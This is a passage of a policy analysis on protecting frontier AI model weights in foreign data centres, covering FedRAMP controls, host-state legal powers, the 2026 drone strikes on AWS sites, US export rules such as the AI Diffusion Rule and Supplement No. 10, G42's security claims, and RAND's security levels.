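One FedRAMP control, SA-9(5) in *System and Services Acquisition (SA)*, does deal with geography. It requires a Class C provider to restrict where it stores and processes federal customers' data, but lets the provider choose the locations. A Class D provider must use locations in the United States, its territories or other places under US jurisdiction. The internet company Cloudflare follows this pattern, as it has FedRAMP locations in eight foreign countries for moderate-impact data but processes high-impact data only in the United States.

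Private model weights are not federal data, so this rule would not stop a Class D provider from keeping them in Abu Dhabi. But FedRAMP designed Class D, its strictest baseline, for sites under American law. Many Class D controls depend on that law, and a foreign operator could adopt all of the other controls without being subject to it.

NIST's guidance on the control, reproduced by myctrl.tools, warns that local laws and policies can hamper forensic work and investigations after a breach. *Data Location and Access* (2014), which the Georgia Technology Authority wrote for the US state's agencies, says that storing data offshore increases the risk that it will come under the host country's sovereign control.

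### What the host state can lawfully do

A foreign government may be able to demand weights under its own law instead of breaking in to get them. Even close US allies have strong powers of this kind.

In the United Kingdom, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers encrypted material that the authorities have lawfully obtained. With the required permission, officials can order a person who holds the key to decrypt the material or, in special circumstances, to hand over the key. The permitted grounds are national security, preventing or detecting crime, and the country's economic well-being. Refusing can lead to up to two years in prison, or up to five in a national security case. The order can require secrecy, and anyone who then reveals the order risks up to five years in prison. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can also issue a warrant, with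 a judicial commissioner's approval, for an intelligence service to extract information from computers.

Malaysia, which has many of south-east Asia's new data centres, gives its police a similar power. Section 116B of the Criminal Procedure Code entitles an officer of inspector's rank or above to access computerised data during a search. The section defines access to include passwords, decryption codes and anything else the officer needs to understand the data.

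Parliaments wrote these laws mainly for ordinary crime and terrorism, and no publicly known case involves model weights. But the laws could make it a crime for a technician in Britain or Malaysia to honour a contract that requires the operator to refuse every request for the weights and report it at once. The resulting access might look like authorised work by an administrator in the operator's logs, and an assessor could find every access control working properly.

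Keeping encryption keys away from data centre staff helps protect stored weights, because staff cannot surrender a key they have never held. It gives less protection once the weights are decrypted to run the model, since police who can enter the building can seize the machines.

A treaty can limit these powers. In 2017, Luxembourg agreed to treat a data centre holding Estonian government data much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonia's consent. A private company does not automatically get this protection by signing a lease.

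American law can also apply abroad. After a theft, a US court could use the CLOUD Act, the law that worries France, to order an American operator to hand over logs from a site in London. If the operator were a foreign company with no American business, investigators would probably need the host state's help, which they couldn't rely on if that state were a suspect. An American operator can also receive conflicting orders from the two governments, and only the host government would have direct power over its local staff.

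Washington can also cut off foreign access to a model altogether. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models over security risks, according to Chow (2026). An order like this protects weights only while the developer controls the machines that run them. It also gives foreign governments a reason to want a copy of the weights that Washington cannot switch off.

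### Staff, owners and suppliers

FedRAMP's staff screening grew out of American institutions. An older version of its screening control, preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, based how often staff were rechecked on their US security clearance or "public trust" level. Few technicians at a foreign data centre would have either.

Insider threats are particularly hard to guard against in the Gulf because so many skilled workers come from abroad. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Checking one engineer's history could require records from three governments, one of which might be the government the developer fears. Foreign workers also need the host state's permission to stay, so an official could pressure them by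 raising a problem with a residence permit, and the operator and developer might never find out.

Microsoft's digital escorts showed that supervision by trusted Americans only partly solves the problem. At a foreign site, the supervisors would at least be in the same room as the technicians, but they would also be subject to the host state's law.

Owners are harder to deal with than staff. The United States can sanction foreign owners, but the consequences depend on who they are. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Sanctioning him would mean a rupture with a government that Washington treats as a close partner. An instruction from G42's owner and a request from the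 UAE's security services could also both come from him.

American investment may reduce this risk. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat and assurances about governance, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors, a change that Just Security expects would give Washington more oversight. A board seat would help with strategy and audits, but it would be of little use if an official arrived at the data centre with an order.

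The host state also has access to the supply chain. Its customs officers can lawfully open the crates before the operator checks the components for tampering, and local firms may install the power, cooling and cables. War on the Rocks warns that outside integrators, which assemble systems from several suppliers' parts, could reintroduce vendors that a deal has excluded or take know-how.

The US government had some influence over data centre security in the UAE while chip exports there required licences with security conditions. A July 2026 rule ended that requirement. Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there, which may make model weights harder to protect.

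### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, counts this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

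AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services suffered outages, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

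Six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted their services elsewhere from backups or from copies they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

The guards, fences, cameras and alarms that a security assessor inspects are meant to keep intruders out and are no defence against a drone. Accreditation schemes do cover backups and alternate sites, and customers with good backups fared much better. But AWS places the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, which protects well against a fire or a power cut but poorly against attacks on several sites in the region.

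AWS reported losing data but did not report any theft, and a developer that keeps other copies of its weights can survive the loss of one. The danger to confidentiality would come in the hours after an attack, when guards leave and firefighters, soldiers and repair crews come in. After the March strikes, the UAE authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon's data centres because of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. They had good reason to, but their decision shows that local authorities can take control of a damaged building. A developer moving its weights out in a hurry might also send them to a data centre that nobody has assessed, unless it has chosen and checked a backup site beforehand.

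An American tenant may make a data centre more likely to be attacked. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

The UAE is considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground halls, according to The Straits Times. Officials may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, though nothing suggests that an American company's weights would go there. G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned. Brookings doubts that such measures would withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. It adds that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

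### Three ways to divide the roles

The table compares three of the ways an American company can place a model abroad, assuming that the operator meets the same security standard in each case.

| Arrangement | Risks it removes or reduces | Risks it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| US operator in an allied country | Foreign ownership; an operator beyond the reach of US courts | Host-state orders, pressure on local staff, some dependence on the host |
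| US tenant in a foreign-owned site | Loss of control over the software, accounts and stored keys | Host-state orders, plus a foreign owner in charge of the doors, power and technicians |
| Foreign operator running an American model | Exposure of the developer's own staff and machines | Nearly all risks to the weights, plus loss of supervision over how people use the model |

The US operator in an allied country has the clearest advantage. US courts can compel it to produce evidence, and it has a large American business to lose. The allied government still has its legal powers, but it has reasons not to use them against the United States, including shared intelligence and defence. However, calling a country allied is a judgement about its current government's aims, and the data centre may still be operating under later governments with different aims.

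A US tenant in a foreign-owned site can choose which weights to upload and can remove them if it loses confidence. The tenant's protection depends on how much of the building it controls. If an American company runs the machines in a locked hall and the foreign owner supplies only space and power, the tenancy is close to the first arrangement. If the owner's technicians replace parts inside the servers, it is closer to the third.

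In the third arrangement, the foreign operator has the model on its own machines. The developer may be unable to supervise users, much as with a stolen copy, and may have no way to retrieve the weights when the contract ends. The operator also sees all the model's answers, which it could use for distillation. This arrangement suits a host state that wants a service Washington cannot interrupt, but that independence also makes it the worst of the three for keeping weights secret. The developer may also not be allowed to agree to it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration has not published its framework for AI models, and that it is unclear whether the framework prohibits sharing models with foreign governments.

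None of the three removes the host state's power to enter the building or protects the building from missiles. Choosing a different country reduces both risks far more than they do.

### Training and serving

Companies use data centres to train new models and to serve finished ones to users, which is called inference. Brookings points out that serving models near users shortens delays, while training can happen almost anywhere.

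The benefit of serving a model locally depends on the task. Light in an optical fibre takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back. A person speaking to a voice assistant might notice that delay, but someone waiting ten minutes for a model to write a program would not. As models do more long tasks, speed becomes a weaker reason to serve them locally, and laws that require data to stay in the country may become a stronger reason than speed.

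A training site holds more worth stealing than a serving site does. It has the newest weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data and the software that reveals how the developer works. A strike or seizure could also interrupt a training run that took months to prepare, and few other sites would be large enough to continue it, whereas the developer can send users elsewhere when a serving site fails.

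Serving a model carries its own risk because it puts complete, working weights in many places and keeps them in memory for as long as the service runs. A developer can limit the damage from theft by serving only older or smaller models from riskier countries. It could not limit the damage this way if it trained its next frontier model there.

A licence that allowed "serving only" would leave a gap, because developers also run unreleased models for research, which Brookings counts as part of frontier development. The machines do much the same work whether a model is serving the public or a few researchers. To close the gap, the licence would have to name the models allowed on the site.

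### The argument over where to build

One reason to build abroad is electricity. A large AI data centre can need several gigawatts, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Local opposition is also growing. Some counties have halted new data centres, and several states are considering it, according to Brookings. Days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). Gulf governments, by contrast, offer cheap energy and quick permits.

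*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

War on the Rocks adds a strategic reason to support American-backed data centres in the Gulf, arguing that they tie the region's states to US technology and keep out Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which already has a cloud region in Riyadh. On this view, slow American approvals make Chinese platforms more attractive. The argument depends on enforceable terms, including weights sealed in protected hardware, logs open to US auditors, and automatic cuts in computing power after a violation. Without them, the article warns, the data centres could become conduits for adversaries. The July 2026 rule weakens the argument in the UAE unless private contracts now contain the terms that licences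 used to impose.

People who want frontier weights to stay in the United States can answer the argument about electricity with recent evidence. Brookings notes that the country is among the fastest at connecting data centres to power, partly because developers build their own power plants beside them. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is twice the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi project.

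The Gulf's lead in speed was also small. According to a model cited by Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and 24 in the United States. Returns in the UAE probably fall below those in the United States once the model includes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. On the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi, insurance at that rate would cost $150 million a year.

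Companies appear to be hesitating. OpenAI had agreed to be the campus's first tenant but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a news story that BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*.

The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States as part of its deal with Washington. An American developer can accept an investor from Abu Dhabi without sending its weights there, although the investor may ask for local capacity in return.

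The two sides also disagree about who would gain leverage over whom. Supporters expect Gulf states to depend on American chips, software and models. Brookings worries that host states could instead gain influence over US decisions, because training clusters are slow and expensive to replace. It compares this, with caveats, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the sites. Both kinds of dependence can exist at once. The host state has the least leverage when the developer can move its work elsewhere within days, which is realistic for serving users but much less so for training.

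Most of the arguments for foreign sites therefore support serving models abroad, not training them there. Reaching foreign users and keeping out Huawei both require good American services in the region, but neither requires the newest weights to be there. Only a severe shortage of electricity at home would justify training a frontier model abroad, and a US-operated site in an allied country would then be safer than a site in the Gulf. Forecasts differ on how much future demand will come from serving. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that serving will use more energy than training from 2027, but also a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, developers could build much of their new capacity abroad and still keep their most valuable weights at home.

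## Attempts to make accreditation a condition of chip exports

The United States can influence security at foreign data centres because it controls exports of the chips they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence and on what terms. For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS therefore set conditions for foreign cloud operators mainly through its controls on the chips they bought.

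### The validated end user programme

In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user programme to data centres. A validated end user is a foreign operator that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers can send it controlled chips without a separate licence for each order. The programme covered countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

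According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), applicants had to give BIS the names of current and potential customers, the network design, and plans for physical security, staff, logging, incidents and suppliers. They also had to state how much computing power each intended use would need, so the application covered the purpose of the work as well as the security of the machines.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments judged the application. They considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, and whether the operator had agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. If they approved, BIS sent the operator a letter with conditions suited to the risk. A condition might bar people working for certain organisations from the site, or limit the computing power the operator could supply to particular countries.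 Operators then had to report to BIS twice a year.

The approval process was closer to a background investigation than to accreditation. The notice called for compliance with "relevant NIST standards" but named no baseline, so two operators could win approval with different safeguards. BIS published the names of approved operators but not their security conditions, so a tenant would have had to ask the operator for its approval letter to learn them.

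### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS replaced this flexible test with a detailed one in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and was published two days later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on where the buyer was located and had its headquarters.

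Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes three tiers of access. The United States and 18 allies kept almost unrestricted access. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, remained largely shut out. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union.

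Each country in the middle tier had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP measures a chip's computing power, and regulators can add it up across a data centre.

The rule let operators get chips outside the national quota by becoming validated end users, a status that came in two kinds. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries. A company with this status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other companies could apply for national status, one country at a time. The rule set limits for them that were intended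 to keep them about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

The owner of the chips had to apply, even if another company ran the building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an owner who could not vouch for everything had to name the other companies involved and might have to get written assurances from them. An American tenant that owned its chips in a foreign building would therefore have been responsible for security provided by the landlord.

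### The security conditions in Supplement No. 10

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet the requirements in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, which has 19 numbered paragraphs (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*). BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but a year for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Compliance date |
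|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High and physical security | 14 | January 2026 |
| AI-specific measures | 15 | January 2026 |
| Ownership | 13, with related rules in 2 and 3 | May 2025 |
| Personnel | 18 | January 2026 |
| Supply chain | 16 and 17, with related rules in 3 | May 2025 |
| Reporting and records | 10 and 11 | May 2025 |

Paragraph 14 required data centres to meet NIST's catalogue in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". It dealt with two of the difficulties in applying FedRAMP to private weights. Operators had to rate advanced weights as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they could not class them as less sensitive than an agency's data. They also did not need an agency sponsor, but an assessor recognised by FedRAMP, with experience of certifying a high-level service, had to attest to their compliance every year.

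The supplement named nine additional controls, including continuous guards and tests in which specialists try to enter the building. It banned windows in the server core and required either a roving patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to detect tampering and have procedures to prevent seizure of the chips. These procedures might stop a thief, but an operator could hardly use them if the host state's police came to take the chips.

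The phrase "consistent with" left much to the assessor's judgment. FedRAMP's high baseline requires federal data to stay in places under US jurisdiction, which is impossible for a site in Abu Dhabi. The supplement did not explain how to treat such controls. It also did not bar operators from choosing and paying their own assessors.

Paragraph 15 added AI-specific measures that went further than any FedRAMP baseline. Operators had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, keep records of how customers used the machines, and store advanced weights on devices that no other organisation used.

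They also had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. Any interface whose limit would let someone extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed, such as a service that only answers users' questions. For a one-terabyte weights file, that threshold is an average of about 63 kilobytes, or about 20 pages of plain text, a second. No FedRAMP baseline sets such a limit. However, the supplement did not mention confidential computing, so it left the same gap for weights in a server's memory.

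Paragraph 13 took the tests of foreign ownership, control or influence that the United States uses for companies doing classified work and applied them to ties with China and the other embargoed countries. Operators had to report most investments from those countries and have no ties to their military or intelligence bodies. The test alone would not have ruled out an owner who was also the host state's national security adviser, as at G42.

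Operators had to deny unescorted access to anyone who was under US sanctions or had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Anyone who had worked for a company based in such a country needed extra vetting. Paragraph 18 did not exclude former officers of the host state's own intelligence service. It also set no technical qualifications for escorts, so it could have allowed an arrangement like Microsoft's.

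Under the supply chain rules, the operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a secure shipping plan, record who held the chips at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. They had 30 days to report theft or signs of tampering. Paragraph 17 required a verifiable method of disposing of old chips. Operators also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries.

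Every February and August, operators had to tell BIS how many advanced chips they had at each site and account for any they had lost, moved or sold. They also had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits, and notify BIS if they failed to meet any condition. BIS could learn from these reports that 1,000 chips had disappeared from a building, but not what the remaining chips were computing.

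### The licence requirement for weights

The rule also controlled the export of model weights. BIS created a new Export Control Classification Number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform that many operations in three months.

BIS exempted published weights, as well as unpublished weights of models less powerful than the best published model. It reasoned that controlling weights anyone could download, or weaker ones, would achieve little.

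For everything else, sending weights abroad required a licence or an exception. BIS would normally approve exports to the allied group and refuse them elsewhere. But the rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contains an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country. They could keep advanced weights in a middle-tier country without a licence if the building met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10, even if its operator was not a validated end user.

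These three paragraphs were probably the closest the US government has come to publishing a standard for frontier weights in foreign data centres. Under the exception, an American tenant could have placed its model in an Emirati-owned data centre in the UAE that met their requirements. The owner would have needed a licence to obtain its own copy to run, and BIS expected to refuse such a licence.

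Validated end users faced a stricter storage rule: outside the allied group, they could keep weights only in a building that a company from the group owned or operated. They also needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the group, although they could run finished models for users there. They could fine-tune a finished model, meaning train it further, if this took no more than a quarter of the computation used in the original training.

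BIS claimed authority over some models that had never been in the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, it can regulate items made abroad with controlled American technology, and it applied this principle to weights trained on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim, and thought it unclear how foreign developers would learn of the requirement or whether they would comply.

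### From non-enforcement to repeal

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, when BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The one-year grace period for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 had eight months left. No operator had to prove that it met them, so there is no record of how many could have, what it would have cost, or whether the assessors would have found the right problems.

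BIS issued three guidance documents in place of the rule. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. Another explained when suppliers need a licence because their chips might be used to train models for China and other embargoed countries. The third listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, and suggested ways to check.

Only the third said much about data centre security. Pote (2025) summarises it in *An Update to the AI Diffusion Rule*, written for Coalfire, the assessment firm that worked on Microsoft's GCC High. BIS considered it a warning sign if a buyer's data centre lacked proper cyber, physical and supply chain security. It recommended that suppliers ask the data centre to attest to its safeguards and, as good practice, visit it or send a qualified third party. A cautious supplier could still ask for evidence of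 FedRAMP High, but it would have to decide for itself what to accept, and would lose a sale if it turned the buyer down.

BIS left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that companies asked whether they still needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, according to Wise (2026) in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*.

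On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that BIS had never enforced the rule. An investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that BIS also removed the validated end user framework for data centres. An operator hoping to use the original 2024 version of that framework should check this against the current regulations.

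Several controls on chips remain, or have returned:

- BIS can still regulate advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal kept this part of the 2025 rule.
- A licence exception for chip manufacturing also survives. It lets private companies develop, produce and store controlled chips before they reach the final user.
- Companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country still need licensed chips, even for their sites elsewhere.
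- Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A separate new control covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

None of these replaces Supplement No. 10. In the five newly restricted countries, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Gayed says this reporting began on 1 December 2026. As BIS describes it, the exemption depends on the company's nationality and the reports, not on how secure the data centre is. An American operator in Malaysia could therefore receive chips without showing BIS a security assessment.

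The repeal removed the only licence requirement that BIS had written specifically for model weights. Commerce can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest ones, but developers no longer have a published standard that a foreign data centre must meet.

### The argument over the 2025 rule

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that US allies and AI companies also objected, arguing that the rule could make American industry less competitive and hold back innovation. Gayed adds that quotas encouraged friendly governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, and calls the control on weights an overreach.

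In response to the complaint that the rule covered too much of the world, BIS argued that a licence requirement for China alone would not stop chips or model weights from reaching Chinese companies through other countries. Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, as Gibson Dunn explains, and BIS believed weights would be even easier to move because a copy can be sent anywhere instantly. BIS also argued that a three-year schedule of quotas would help companies plan.

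Later events partly support BIS. Chinese developers trained models in south-east Asian data centres, and in November 2026 the Trump administration itself imposed licence requirements on five countries outside the embargoed group because of diversion. But the new rule adds only those five countries, not the whole world, and sets no national quotas. One can accept BIS's concern about subsidiaries and still think that Israel or an EU country should not have needed a quota.

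These objections mostly concern quotas, tiers and the reach of American law, and are much weaker against the security conditions. A government could require a data centre to keep weights on dedicated machines without limiting how many chips the country may import. The conditions would have been expensive to meet, and Gibson Dunn describes the application process as intensive, but an operator planning a multibillion-dollar site can absorb costs that would deter a small cloud company. BIS removed the conditions along with the quotas because both were part of the same scheme.

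A more serious objection to the conditions is that FedRAMP High might have given officials too much confidence. It is only one part of RAND's SL4 benchmark, and GCC High passed it without full evidence. Paragraph 15 would have filled some of the gaps, but the supplement did not require an independent assessor to attest to it. Defenders could fairly answer that an imperfect test with published requirements is better than letting suppliers decide for themselves. Their case would have been stronger if BIS had first tried the conditions at a few sites.

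### Negotiated licences and G42's framework

Without a common standard, operators in the Gulf had to negotiate their own terms. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. The UAE had first agreed to invest in the United States. G42, which had won licences under the Biden administration, argued that its security was good enough for it to own the latest chips too.

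In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At Nvidia's published speeds, each approval covers well over a billion TPP. This exceeds the 2025 rule's three-year quota for a middle-tier country, although the rule would have given validated end users separate allowances.

The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish these requirements, and US law generally keeps export licence files confidential. The announcement therefore does not show whether the requirements include FedRAMP High, an independent assessor or any rule about weights.

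G42 says it runs American chips inside a Regulated Technology Environment, developed with the US and UAE governments, and calls this a "gold standard". In an undated statement, it lists access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated systems, all in line with "NIST SP 800-53 principles".

The word "principles" makes this claim hard to test. A company could follow the general approach of NIST's catalogue and still omit the controls that matter most for protecting weights. G42 named no baseline, assessor or test results in its statement.

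Semafor gives more detail about G42's security, much of it from G42 itself. The company uses only Western hardware, does not let Chinese nationals work in its data centres, and keeps the computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment. Its encryption meets FIPS 140-2, an older version of the US standard for encryption products. Monitoring equipment tracks computing activity in real time and could flag a customer who appears to be training a very large model.

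G42 also plans to verify where its chips are and to use cryptography to track how customers use them. It refers to "token-level tracking" but doesn't explain whether a token means a piece of a model's output or a digital pass. These are stated intentions, so they shouldn't count as safeguards until the company shows them working.

| Subject | Public record | G42's own account | What an outsider cannot check |
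|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Approval for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | It will verify their location and who controls them | How many have arrived and where they are |
| Security standard | The licence has conditions | Controls follow NIST "principles" | Which controls apply and how well they work |
| Staff | No published vetting rules | Screening, and no Chinese nationals | Who does the screening and what it would catch |
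| Use of the chips | The licence requires reports | Live monitoring, with cryptographic tracking planned | What customers run and what G42 reports |

Humain's approval rests on the same announcement, so the same questions apply to its Saudi sites.

US officials may know much more than the public does. Negotiation can produce better conditions than a general rule because officials can address a particular owner or host state, which Supplement No. 10 largely did not do. But a developer deciding where to put its weights cannot rely on conditions it has never seen. Officials can also trade security against other aims, such as investment, without outsiders knowing.

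The conditions may not last, since the July 2026 rule ended licensing for chip exports to the UAE. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule then restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. Those groups included the UAE and Saudi Arabia when BIS set the requirements in 2023, so operators there need to check whether the July exemption still holds.

A tenant can already ask G42 or Humain for the security terms of the company's licence, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and for the latest independent test of each term. It can also write paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the abandoned supplement into its lease, although they haven't yet been tried in practice.

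## What would have to be added to protect weights

Now that BIS has repealed Supplement No. 10, the only lists of what else a data centre needs before it holds frontier weights have no legal force. The most detailed are the benchmarks in RAND's 2024 study and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues that builds on them. Both mainly address AI developers, and a developer that rents space abroad would find some of the measures hard to obtain, however much it paid.

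### Measures for SL3, SL4 and SL5

Each of RAND's levels includes everything from the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures that most directly protect weights.

| Level | Access to the weights | Building | Machines | Existing standard on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Staff use only interfaces that make copying hard; no outside service has access | Two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route in; frequent sweeps for intruders | Devices that the developer shares with no other organisation | NIST SP 800-171 |
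| SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | More guards, a log of every entry, no personal devices nearby | Confidential computing; hardware whose code has passed an audit | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except when the model serves users | Supervision of everyone who enters | Mathematical proof that key hardware works as intended; very few trusted suppliers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

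Two of the SL3 measures would be hard to meet at a rented site. RAND wants the developer or a specialist security firm to guard the machines, not the building's owner. It also bars outside services from accessing the weights, but an operator's administrators can often reach them in a server's memory. A tenant that relied on a foreign operator's guards and technicians would therefore fall short of SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders rather than foreign intelligence services.

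SL3 also changes how the developer's own staff work. They can use functions checked by the security team, such as a service that returns only text. If they need to run arbitrary code on the weights, they can use a machine that releases data very slowly, or an isolated network in a room that storage devices may not enter or leave. In RAND's example, the slow machine releases less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte file, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year, or about 300 bytes a second. Supplement No. 10 required a special review only for interfaces about 200 times faster. RAND also advises setting the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief.

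Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. Loading a new model at a foreign site would count as making a copy, so the developer would need this approval every time it updated the model there.

SL4 is a much bigger step. RAND doesn't trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so specialised hardware has to enforce the limits there. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four, and then to eight at SL5, because a capable state may know of many unreported software flaws. At SL4 the organisation also tries to steal its own weights, tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. For an operator such as G42, vetting investors would include vetting the UAE's national security adviser.

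Many of the SL5 measures did not exist as products when RAND wrote its list, and it called for research into special hardware that could process users' queries while keeping the weights locked inside.

### Where FedRAMP High and impact level 6 fit

The comparison in the last column of the table is RAND's. SP 800-171 is NIST's set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. FedRAMP High is only one of the measures for SL4. A data centre that meets it may not even reach SL3, because FedRAMP High does not require dedicated machines or restrict staff to interfaces that make copying weights hard.

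RAND does not place the Defense Department's impact level 6 (IL6) on its scale. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for browsing the SL5 requirements, describes IL6 as FedRAMP High plus the controls for US national security systems, an overlay for classified information and the department's own additions. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build the complete SL5 standard on IL6. They therefore treat IL6 as stricter than FedRAMP High but short of SL5.

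Any more exact placement is guesswork. IL6 does not necessarily correspond to SL4, even though it protects information up to Secret, one step below the Top Secret protection that RAND associates with SL5. Classification depends on how much harm a leak would do, not on which attackers a system can stop, which is what security levels measure. An IL6 cloud could have excellent staff vetting and still lack a hardware limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues plan to publish a control-by-control comparison of IL6 and SL5, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

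### The draft SL5 standard

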